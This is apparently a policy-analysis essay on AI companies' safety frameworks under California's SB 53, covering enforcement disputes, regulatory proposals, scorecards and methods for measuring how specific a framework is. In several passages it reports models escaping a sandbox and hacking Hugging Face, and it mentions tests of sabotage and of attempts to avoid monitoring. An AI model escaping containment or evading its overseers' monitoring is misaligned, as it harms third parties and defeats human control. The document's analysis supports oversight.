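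The two sides also disagreed about whether the model had shown long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had not, but the company has no definitive test for this and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

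OpenAI was uncertain about the model's cybersecurity capability and treated it as High in that category as a precaution, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about autonomy, the model would have needed the safeguards under either reading of the clause.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No ruling or penalty over this release has become public, so the meaning of the clause remains unsettled.

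In Nolan's account, OpenAI disputed what its Preparedness Framework meant but did not argue that the framework fell outside SB 53. This supports the view that the Preparedness Framework was the document the state could enforce until May, when OpenAI published a compliance framework. The new text doesn't tie any risk tier to a particular safeguard, so The Midas Project would have found it much harder to make the same allegation under it.

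### Lessons for drafting

The table shows how four invented clauses would have applied to GPT-5.3-Codex.

| Invented clause | Would the model have needed the safeguards? | What could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|
| "We will apply misalignment safeguards to every model with a High cybersecurity rating." | Yes | Whether the company describes the safeguards in its system card |
| "We will apply them if the model also completes half of our 20-hour tasks without help." | Depends on the score | The score, if the company publishes it |
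| "We will apply them if the model also has long-range autonomy." | Depends on the company's judgement | Very little |
| "We will apply safeguards appropriate to each model's risks." | No clear answer | Almost nothing |

The third clause is close to what OpenAI says it meant. It looks more precise than the fourth, but without a test for autonomy it leaves the company nearly as much discretion. A drafter who adds a second condition to a promise therefore needs to say how the company will measure that condition.

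A cautious lawyer might draw the opposite lesson and choose the fourth clause. The Midas Project could bring its allegation only because OpenAI's framework linked a rating to a kind of safeguard. If the framework had been vaguer, the group would have had nothing to compare with the release. This is the clearest example so far of a specific promise causing legal trouble, although here that meant only bad publicity and a possible fine.

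Ambiguous wording in a safety framework may not protect the developer that wrote it. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and a judge might read a framework the same way. An honest misreading would not excuse a breach either, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers only statements.

OpenAI could also simply have amended the clause before the release and published its reasons. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. He summarized its requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and change it when necessary. A company can therefore safely make exact promises if someone checks them against each new model before release.

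The Midas Project made a second allegation in September, about OpenAI's Astra models. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the group's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so. This claim should be easier to check than the first, because an outsider can look for the assessment without knowing anything about the model's internal tests. OpenAI and its critics could still disagree about whether the GPT-6 Astra system card, which reports test results on sabotage and attempts to avoid monitoring, counts as an assessment of loss of control. There would be less room for disagreement if the framework named the document and its publication date.

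### The July incident and the Critical threshold

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Critics asked whether OpenAI had passed the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, at which the company promises in its Preparedness Framework to halt development.

Calvin told Fortune (2026) that "it looks awfully like this internally deployed model met the critical criteria", and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Johnston thought a plain reading of the framework would give the same answer. The specific threshold was valuable because it let them compare a real incident against it. But they could not settle the matter because OpenAI had most of the evidence about what the models could do. In September, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra model might reach Critical.

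The legal position had changed since February, because OpenAI's new compliance framework omits the promise to halt development. Even if the critics were right about the models, the state would probably have struggled to penalise OpenAI for continuing.

### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 on 21 August. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) described the company as the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law, which it had once opposed. The request followed the Hugging Face hack, which did not fall under the state's disclosure and enforcement rules. The public learned of the hack because OpenAI chose to reveal it. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

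SB 53's list of critical safety incidents includes loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A model can break into another company's systems without either of these happening.

OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require monitoring for potential serious incidents. It defined these as behaviour that could defeat another organisation's security and put that organisation's confidential data at risk. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, so that models couldn't get around a developer's internal controls.

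These changes would produce more information about events inside AI companies but would probably add less detail to the public frameworks. A company might have to explain how it monitors a model during training, but in the requests that Constantin reported, OpenAI did not ask for numerical thresholds, fixed testing intervals or outside checks. California also keeps individual incident reports confidential, so most of the new detail would go to officials.

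OpenAI's definition is also narrow. Because both parts must apply, it may exclude a model that takes over a stranger's computers to run its own programs without endangering confidential data. The proposal would have covered the kind of incident OpenAI had just suffered, but not others that are just as relevant to loss of control.

### California's plans for outside verification

On 18 September, Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave California's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The agency had to consider whether independent organisations should verify developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, and whether these verifiers should work on site. It also had to consider a wider definition of reportable incidents and a "kill switch" for frontier models.

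Earlier that month, Newsom had signed two laws that prepare for such checks. SB 813 sets up a system for approving independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The executive order gives the agency until May 2027 to publish the application criteria for verifiers and until December 2027 to meet its first duties on auditors. Neither deadline could have affected the frameworks that companies wrote in 2026.

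The resulting recommendations went further than the order. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the agency proposed on 18 November that the state should set baseline standards instead of the companies. Independent testers would examine models during training, development and deployment. The state could order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors.

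| Proposal | Reportable incidents | Outside checks | Likely effect on public frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Potential breaches of third parties' security and confidential data, including during training | None among the reported requests | More on monitoring and cybersecurity |
| Executive order, September | A range of loss-of-control incidents | Verification of frameworks, model reports and risk assessments | Depends on the verifiers' standards |
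| State recommendations, November | Wider than SB 53 | Testing and verification at every stage | Less room to choose undemanding promises |

Independent verification, like the Illinois audits, would help little if the framework itself were vague. Baseline standards address that problem more directly, because a company could no longer reduce its obligations by writing less. But standards that specify safeguards don't guarantee a detailed public document. A company could meet them in full and publish one sentence saying so, unless the state also specifies what it must publish.

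The November proposals are not yet law. Until the legislature acts, companies still decide for themselves how exact most of their promises are.

### Investigations into safety statements

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face hack and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. His office was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law, according to its statement *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

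California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 15 November. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that the suit accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims. A court has yet to decide whether OpenAI's statements were false.

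The suit concerns what OpenAI did as well as what it wrote, so vaguer documents would have been only a partial defence. A company that says nothing specific about its monitoring may be harder to accuse of lying about it, but it can still be sued if one of its models attacks somebody. The suit came after all the framework revisions from 2025 to July 2026, so only the prospect of such a case could have influenced them.

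Federal investigators were looking at similar questions. Duball noted reports at the start of October that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was likely to escalate its inquiry into OpenAI and other developers (*OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It reportedly requested documents about incidents and safeguards.

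The FTC's power over deceptive practices long predates the AI disclosure laws and isn't limited to the documents they require. A misleading claim in a voluntary framework, system card or blog post could therefore lead to FTC action, even if the company addresses its California obligations in a separate compliance framework. This reduces the protection a separate framework offers, though a company can still openly withdraw a voluntary promise without deceiving anyone.

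Meanwhile, companies were making new voluntary promises. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that the White House released with some of the leading developers. Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, saw it as a step towards self-regulation that was positive in many ways but left questions about frontier AI governance unanswered. If a company publicly claims to follow the commitment but doesn't, that claim could become evidence of deception.

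### Revisions around the start of EU enforcement

The European Commission gained the power to fine model providers on 2 August 2026. OpenAI had published its compliance framework on 28 May, and xAI had published a rewritten framework that adopts the EU Code's vocabulary on 30 June.

The xAI revision is the better evidence of European influence, because the company already had a framework that it said complied with California's law. Europe's approaching enforcement powers are a plausible reason for rewriting it that summer, but they don't explain why xAI removed its numerical limits, since the Code asks for measurable risk tiers.

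Anthropic's revision of its voluntary policy on 8 July has no obvious connection with the European deadline.

Public frameworks don't reliably show what the AI Office has asked of companies since August, because a company may respond by changing only its private text. A demand for clearer thresholds would matter most for the detail of these documents, but outsiders would notice it less easily than a fine or an order to withdraw a model.

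### Advice on how detailed frameworks should be

On 10 November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify*, a report on putting SB 53 into practice. According to the report, the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years include how detailed frameworks should be, which companies to cover, and how to sort incident reports. It isn't official guidance, but one of its writers has since joined the state office that receives those reports. Another now works for Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

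Carnegie treats SB 53 mainly as a way to collect evidence for later policy. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. To serve this purpose, a framework must be exact enough that someone could find it wrong and legislators could learn which tests work.

Governments face what the Carnegie report calls an evidence dilemma. They may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Numerical thresholds can go out of date quickly, as those in xAI's February 2025 draft did. If a state had written that draft's example limits into law, companies would have spent their time on figures that were poor measures of danger.

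*Regulating the Frontier* (Bailey, 2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This is similar to the reasoning behind SB 53, which an analysis for the California State Assembly described as "a very light-touch approach". The state's November recommendations move away from that approach.

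Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a federal law should keep requirements current by letting an agency adjust which elements a framework must contain and which incidents companies must report. The Hugging Face hack eight months later was a good reason to let an agency update the list of incidents, since California's was already too narrow. Political support for stricter rules is less certain. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the most demanding state proposals for frontier models failed to gain traction while more moderate ones became law.

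A state could require companies to make specific commitments without setting the numbers itself. Each company would have to name a threshold, the test for it, the person who decides and the date of the next review, and could revise any of these if it published a reason. Such rules would have forced OpenAI to say how it measures long-range autonomy before it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Companies could replace a bad test, but they could also set a threshold so high that no model reaches it, which is a reason to add some minimum standards.

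## What external scorecards show

Three groups have scored AI companies' disclosures or safety frameworks more than once, and their results don't agree. University researchers found that transparency fell sharply in 2025. SaferAI lowered its scores for Google DeepMind and xAI after both revised their frameworks that year. A panel of experts gave Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks higher grades in July 2026 than in December 2025, but lowered its grades for Google DeepMind's and xAI's.

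### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies tell the public about their flagship models. Researchers from Stanford and other universities check each company against 100 indicators, such as the size of the training data, and award points where it discloses enough. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported a mean score of 40.69, down from 58 in 2024.

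| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Companies | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | Revised 100 |
| Who gathered the information | The researchers | The companies | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six |

Much of the rise to 58 in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* came from a new way of collecting information. The indicators were the same as in the first edition, so easier criteria don't explain the rise. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies for reports, and counted facts that companies made public for the first time in those reports. Companies released new information on 16.6 indicators on average. Readers gained from this, though some of the new facts were minor. Several companies, for example,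 only clarified that they had not used human labour to create training data.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers changed the indicators, the companies and the reporting together. They added indicators on new subjects and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several old ones stricter so that companies had to disclose something useful. A company that published the same information as in 2024 could therefore lose points.

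Four of the 13 companies were new to the index and scored poorly: DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them, the 2025 mean would be about 49, and the 17-point fall would be about half as large. Five of the developers that were scored in 2024 were missing in 2025, which makes the two means even less comparable.

Companies also cooperated less. The researchers contacted 23 companies in 2025, and seven (30%) submitted reports, compared with 74% in 2024. They also scored six companies that didn't submit reports, including Anthropic and xAI, using information they gathered themselves with some help from an AI agent. They found that companies that write their own reports score considerably higher, partly because they put more effort into disclosure. But lack of cooperation can't explain the whole decline, because OpenAI, Google and Meta submitted reports in both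 years and their scores still fell by 14, 6 and 29 points, respectively.

At least some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) connects Meta's fall from 60 to 31 with its failure to release a technical report for Llama 4. Several large companies probably became less transparent about their models, but the drop from 58 to 41 exaggerates the change.

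Little of the index concerns catastrophic risk. In the 2025 edition, 34 of the indicators cover what goes into a model, including 12 on how the company acquired its data and nine on computing and its environmental effects. Others cover distribution, usage policies and economic impact. Risks and safeguards are in the section on the model itself, along with its basic properties and capabilities. A company can therefore lose many points even if its disclosures about biological weapons and loss of control stay the same. OpenAI, for example, scored nothing for basic model information such as size and architecture, which it has mostly withheld since GPT-4.

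Wan and colleagues found that companies generally disclosed risk evaluations but often said too little about their methods for outsiders to reproduce the results. Reed and colleagues had found similar gaps in three system cards from that spring.

Companies that signed the EU Code scored slightly higher than those that didn't, mostly on "downstream" items such as usage policies. This doesn't show that signing made them more open, because companies chose whether to sign, and those that already disclosed more may have found it easier. Signing also had little time to change anything, since the Code came out in July 2025 and the researchers finalised their scores before October. With only 13 companies, a single company can also change a group's average substantially. If six companies averaged 40, adding IBM, which scored 95, would raise the average to 48.

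The same dates make the index nearly useless for judging the laws' effect. The scored models listed in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and xAI's Grok 3, all released before the EU duties began. The latest edition is from December 2025, so the index has no scores from after SB 53 took effect.

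### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI scores safety frameworks, so its ratings are much more relevant to catastrophic risk. Its 2025 study applied 65 weighted criteria to twelve companies' frameworks. SaferAI adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. SaferAI accepts that low scores may be natural for such a young field, since the other industries have had decades of practice.

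SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. That is triple the median score. It is also higher than any company's own score, because different companies do best on different criteria. Nearly half of the available marks are for commitments that no company has fully made.

Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes a scale on which a company gets 0% for a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the principle and 100% if its measures are exemplary. SaferAI, for example, lowered xAI's score after the company dropped its promise to use outside red teams. If a criterion on outside red-teaming carried 1% of the total weight (an invented figure), a fall from 50% to 0% on it would lower the company's overall score by half a percentage point.

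That score would be the same whether or not xAI kept hiring red teams, because SaferAI rates written commitments. A company could keep its marks after promising outside testing and never arranging it, and a company that tested thoroughly but wrote nothing about it would get none. The ratings are therefore poor evidence about safety, though they are good evidence about documents. SaferAI scores commitments because legislators increasingly treat frameworks as a way to hold companies to account, and outsiders can hold a company only to what it has written.

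The study had only one round, so its median can't show a trend. SaferAI had published ratings before, but on a different scale. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, which introduced the first ratings, counted a grade above 4 out of 5 as strong, while by July 2025 SaferAI was using percentages and 65 criteria. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did worse that July than in October 2024, but the change in method could change a company's result even if its framework stayed the same.

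Anthropic's scores give a rough idea of how precise the percentages are. SaferAI gave the company 35% in July 2025 and 34% in the later study, although Anthropic didn't revise its voluntary framework between May 2025 and February 2026. The one-point drop probably came from rescoring, so differences that small are probably not meaningful.

SaferAI's comparisons of successive versions are better evidence of change because they apply one set of criteria to both texts. They cover only Google DeepMind and xAI, and their published tables list only losses. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, but the 2025 scores predate Anthropic's version 3.0, Meta's much longer framework and OpenAI's compliance framework.

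### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six domains. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, added the French company Mistral and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. The institute's own expert panel graded the four indicators on safety frameworks, but the indicators came from SaferAI, so the institute's and SaferAI's scorecards are less independent than they look.

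The panel reads evidence the institute collected from public documents and a company survey. The institute converts the panel's letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages them. It stopped collecting evidence for the two editions on 8 November 2025 and 3 June 2026, so the comparison spans the date when SB 53 took effect.

| Company | Framework grade, December 2025 | Framework grade, July 2026 | Overall score, December 2025 | Overall score, July 2026 |
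|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | D+ | D | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | F | F | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | Not graded | 0.33 |

Only the first five companies have published safety frameworks. Their framework grades, converted to numbers, averaged 1.90 in December and 1.94 in July, so they barely changed. Overall scores fell for seven of the eight companies that appear in both editions, though only slightly for the top three.

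Five companies had published what the Future of Life Institute called "fuller frameworks" as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. But the institute concluded that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Reviewers noted that thresholds were rarely quantitative, as in earlier editions. This supports the prediction that disclosure laws would lead companies to cover more subjects but not in more exact terms.

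Anthropic's grade rose even though it had removed its main pause commitment in February 2026. Reviewers considered its framework the most detailed and credited the company for outside reviews of its risk reports. One of them also judged that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Both views can be right because a framework can become more specific while its commitments weaken, but a single letter grade combines the two.

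News coverage suggested a clearer retreat than the grades did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) emphasised the finding that four leading companies had weakened their pause commitments, but the average framework grade had hardly changed.

### How far the grades can be compared

The panel shrank from eight members to seven between the two editions. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left, and Robert Trager joined. Six people served on both panels, so the institute is right that the composition changed little. But only some of the reviewers grade each domain, and they choose how to weight the indicators. In December the minimum was three reviewers per domain. If one of three reviewers were replaced by someone who graded a full letter lower, the average would fall by a third of a point, about one step on the scale.

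The Future of Life Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't compare grades from just the six reviewers who stayed on the panel. That comparison would be the simplest way to separate a change in the frameworks from a change in the panel.

Reviewers may also have raised their expectations. For the December edition, the institute showed them how its indicators relate to the EU Code, and by July it had added SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act. It told reviewers to treat these only as context, but a reviewer who has just read that New York will require a framework to describe matters "in detail" may judge a vague one more harshly.

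Some of the July criticism concerns changes that companies made before the December edition. OpenAI added its competitor clause in April 2025, and in September 2025 Google DeepMind deleted its sentence on holding back a model. Google DeepMind revised its framework only once more in the period, in April 2026. That revision added lower capability thresholds, yet the company's grade fell from C+ to C. Either the panel had become stricter or it took the September changes more seriously the second time, so the lower grade is poor evidence that Google DeepMind's framework got worse between the two editions.

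The letter grades also make small changes look large. OpenAI's overall score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28, but the table in the July report lowers its grade from C+ to C. The text of the same report gives the company a C+. The table seems to be right, because the other grades are rounded down. Anthropic's 2.66, for example, counts as a C+ because a B- starts at 2.7. The web edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes a different scale, with no pluses or minuses.

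The framework grades have the same problem, and the report doesn't include the underlying scores. If the same rule applies, Anthropic's rise from C+ to B- could be a gain of anywhere from a hundredth of a point to more than half a point.

The overall scores are even less suitable for measuring detail because they also cover safety benchmark results, whistleblowing policies and, since July, military work. One indicator gives credit for completing the institute's own survey. Meta did not respond for the December edition but completed the survey for July's, while xAI stopped responding. Another indicator records whether a company signed the EU Code, so using the overall score to test whether signing improves a company's practices would partly measure the signature itself.

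### What the panel thought of the testing

The "Risk Assessment" domain covers the tests that companies have run and disclosed, so it relates more closely to system cards than to frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI each fell from B to C+ in this domain, Google DeepMind stayed at C+, and Meta rose from D to D+.

In these grades, Anthropic's framework gained marks while its tests lost them. The hypothesis that detail moved from frameworks into system cards predicts the opposite. Reviewers complained that hardly any company had obtained a truly independent review, and that none had run a trial with human participants for the flagship model being assessed. Anthropic's May 2025 card had included such a trial.

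This is weak evidence against the hypothesis, though, because the panel judged how good the tests were as well as how fully companies reported them. A company could describe poor tests in detail and still get a low grade. The panel also finished before Anthropic's August risk report and the September system cards for Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

### Why the scorecards disagree

| Scorecard | What earns a high score | Period compared | Direction |
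|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Publishing facts about a model, including its data, computing and use | 2024 to 2025 | Down, by an uncertain amount |
| SaferAI | Commitments that match established risk management | Successive versions within 2025 | Down for Google DeepMind and xAI on some criteria; no industry trend |
| Future of Life Institute, frameworks | A good framework, in the experts' judgement | November 2025 to June 2026 | Up for Anthropic and Meta, down for Google DeepMind and xAI, unchanged for OpenAI |
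| Future of Life Institute, risk assessment | Good tests and independent checks | November 2025 to June 2026 | Down for Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI; up for Meta |
| Future of Life Institute, overall | Good results across six domains | November 2025 to June 2026 | Down for seven of eight companies |

Meta did worse on one measure and better on another. It lost 29 points on the transparency index because it disclosed much less about Llama 4 than about its earlier models, and perhaps also because the indicators had become stricter. A year after Llama 4, it published a framework with named decision-makers and new capability tests, and its framework grade rose from D+ to C-. Over this period, Meta disclosed less about its training data but more about its policy on biological weapons.

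Anthropic's grade depends mainly on whether a scorecard gives more weight to detail or to firm commitments. Its expert grade rose after the February 2026 rewrite, but a scorecard that gave most of its marks for firm commitments could easily have lowered the grade for the same text.

xAI did badly on all three scorecards, but for different reasons. It scored 14 on the transparency index because it disclosed so little about Grok 3. SaferAI marked down its framework because promises had become options. The expert panel lowered its framework grade from D+ to D in an edition that came after xAI's December framework, despite that text's new references to outside standards. The panel's main complaints were that nobody had clear authority to make decisions and that crossing a threshold didn't lead to any particular action, and xAI could have added many more standards without fixing either.

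## Measuring specificity by analysing the text

The scorecards' panels and criteria change over time. A researcher can avoid this problem by applying fixed counting rules to passages on the same subject in documents with known dates. These counts also have errors, which researchers who study company reports have measured.

### Four measures

| Measure | Formula | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged share | Hedged commitment verbs ÷ all commitment verbs | Commitment strength |
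| Detail density | 1,000 × (numbers + dates + named bodies) ÷ words | Specificity |
| Statutory overlap | Five-word runs also found in the statute ÷ all five-word runs | Copying from the law |
| Checkable share | Sentences an outsider could check ÷ all sentences | Verifiability |

A commitment verb describes something the company might undertake to do. It counts as hedged if the company qualifies it with discretionary language such as "may", "could" or "aim to".

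Overlap is the share of a passage's runs of five consecutive words that also appear in the statute. A 100-word passage contains 96 such runs, so if 24 of them appear in the statute, the overlap is 25%. The test is strict because changing one word can eliminate five matches.

A program can largely calculate the first three measures, but a human coder has to judge the checkable share. For each sentence, the coder asks what would show it to be false and whether an outsider could find that out. "We will publish test results on release day" counts as checkable. "Our staff will test every model on Mondays" is just as precise but doesn't count, because outsiders can't see the tests.

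### Coding the documents

1. Collect every dated version, using archives where a company has replaced the old file.
2. Split the text into clauses, each with one actor and one action.
3. Match clauses on the same subject, and list those that have no match as additions or deletions. Search the company's other documents before calling anything deleted.
4. Hide the dates and shuffle the clauses, so that coders who expect the law to have made texts vaguer can't favour that result. Terms such as "TFAIA", OpenAI's abbreviation for SB 53, also need replacing because they reveal that a passage is recent.
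5. Have two people code the clauses separately, and measure how often they agree.

Raw agreement is misleading because two coders will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by luck) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by luck)

Suppose two coders judge whether 100 sentences are checkable.

| | Coder B: checkable | Coder B: not checkable |
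|---|---|---|
| Coder A: checkable | 40 | 20 |
| Coder A: not checkable | 10 | 30 |

Coders A and B agree on 70 of 100 sentences, so observed agreement is 0.70. Coder A calls 60% of the sentences checkable and coder B calls 50%. By chance, they would both choose "checkable" 30% of the time (0.6 × 0.5) and both choose "not checkable" 20% of the time (0.4 × 0.5), for a total expected agreement of 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

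Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one category is rare, as checkable sentences may be in safety frameworks. If two coders each mark five of 100 sentences as checkable but never mark the same one, they still agree on 90. Kappa is then about −0.05, slightly worse than chance.

Simple categories help annotators agree. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Calamai, Balalau and Suchanek, 2025), a study of text about climate change, reported a kappa of 0.395 when two people sorted a model's apparent mistakes into real errors, debatable cases and faulty labels. Kappa rose to 0.591 when they judged only whether each error was real.

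### OpenAI's two passages on external testing

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers external testing in three bullet points, and its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 does so in a short section. Both cover outside evaluation of models, stress testing of safeguards and expert opinions for the Safety Advisory Group, in the same order.

The counts below leave out headings, OpenAI's own name and a cross-reference to another section. One person's count is enough to show the method, but a real study would need two coders.

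| Measure | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 177 words, 7 sentences | 87 words, 3 sentences |
| Hedged share | 2 of 6 (33%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| Detail density, counting each body once | 5.6 | 11.5 |
| Detail density, counting every mention | 22.6 | 11.5 |
| Overlap with SB 53's item on third parties | 0% | 0% |
| Checkable share | 0 of 7 | 0 of 3 |

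The tripling of the hedged share exaggerates the change, because all four uses of "will" in the older passage depend on a condition. In two, OpenAI will work with third parties if it deems "that a deployment warrants" it and if testing is available. The other two describe how the Safety Advisory Group will use expert opinions if it gets any. If conditional promises counted as hedged, both passages would be 100% hedged.

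Conditional promises would be better placed in their own category, because they bind the company a little. The newer text allows OpenAI to decide that a launch warrants outside stress testing, find a good tester and then decline to use one, which the older text ruled out.

A simple word search would also have miscounted the older passage. Its third "may" describes the outside experts, who "may not necessarily be AI experts", and does not hedge a commitment. Including it would raise the hedged share to 43%.

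Detail density is even less reliable here. Both passages name only one body, the Safety Advisory Group, which the older passage mentions four times and the newer one once. Counting every mention makes the older passage look twice as specific. Counting the group once per passage reverses the result, because the newer passage is shorter. Neither passage names an outside tester or gives a date.

The measure can't detect a paraphrase, so the zero overlap with SB 53 doesn't show that the law had no influence. OpenAI's newer passage refers to assessing risk and to "the sufficiency of safety mitigations". The law's item on third parties has the same two subjects but words them differently.

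The newer passage is weaker than the older one, but outsiders can't check any sentence in either. They can't see whether OpenAI thought a deployment warranted testing, and a company can't break a promise that it "may" do something.

In the archived 2023 beta of its framework, OpenAI wrote that its Preparedness team "will" coordinate with a named internal team for third-party auditing, and that sentence has no conditions. Some of the softening may therefore have happened by April 2025, before the EU duties began. OpenAI gives the specific information about testing on a separate web page, where it names METR and lists what outsiders assessed for GPT-5, including long-horizon autonomy, scheming, planning laboratory work and offensive cybersecurity. Anyone who counted only the two frameworks would conclude that OpenAI discloses almost nothing about external testing.

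### Methods tested on company reports

Accounting research has a measure similar to detail density. In *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) studied the section of American annual reports in which companies describe their main risks. They used software to count seven kinds of specific term (people, places, organisations, percentages, sums of money, times and dates) and divided the total by the number of words. A company that names Microsoft as its supplier scores higher than one that mentions "one supplier".

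To check the measure, accounting students were asked to rate 95 disclosures, and 94 ratings came back. The correlation between those ratings and the software's scores was 0.51. That is respectable for such a simple count, but it means the scores and ratings share only about a quarter of their variation. The measure is good enough to compare thousands of companies, because many of the errors should average out, but they won't average out across five or six AI developers.

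Hope and colleagues also mention a lawsuit that suggests vague disclosure can carry legal risk. In 2015, investors sued the retailer Wayfair because it had discussed the risk of competition without naming Overstock as a competitor.

Firmer wording seems to attract more lawsuits. Badawi and Baker (2026), in *Fact, Opinion, and the Function of Securities Law*, trained a language model on several hundred hand-coded sentences to distinguish facts from opinions, and applied it to 17,276 annual reports. Companies that put more factual language in their risk sections were more likely to face a securities lawsuit in the following years. But their share prices also tended to rise in the weeks after they changed the wording.

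Their classifier is accurate, with F1 scores of 0.90 for facts and 0.91 for opinions, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flagged sentences that belong in the category with the share of sentences in the category that the model finds. Distinguishing facts from opinions is probably easier than judging specificity, because the wording often makes clear which one a sentence is.

Research on climate promises is closer to the problem of safety frameworks. In *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) divided the number of non-specific climate commitments by the number of all climate commitments to create a "cheap talk index", which they applied to 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020. Companies that publicly supported a voluntary disclosure standard scored about four percentage points higher on the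 index, after financial controls, while those that an investor campaign had singled out for pressure scored about four points lower. If the same held for AI, signing a voluntary code would be poor evidence that a company's promises were specific.

The weakest part of the method is the classifier that the index uses to judge whether a paragraph is specific. *Detecting Greenwashing* (Calamai, Balalau and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 61 works, notes that the people who labelled the training paragraphs barely agreed with each other. They scored 0.17 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa on which 0 again means agreement no better than chance. The survey suggests that the task may not have been well defined.

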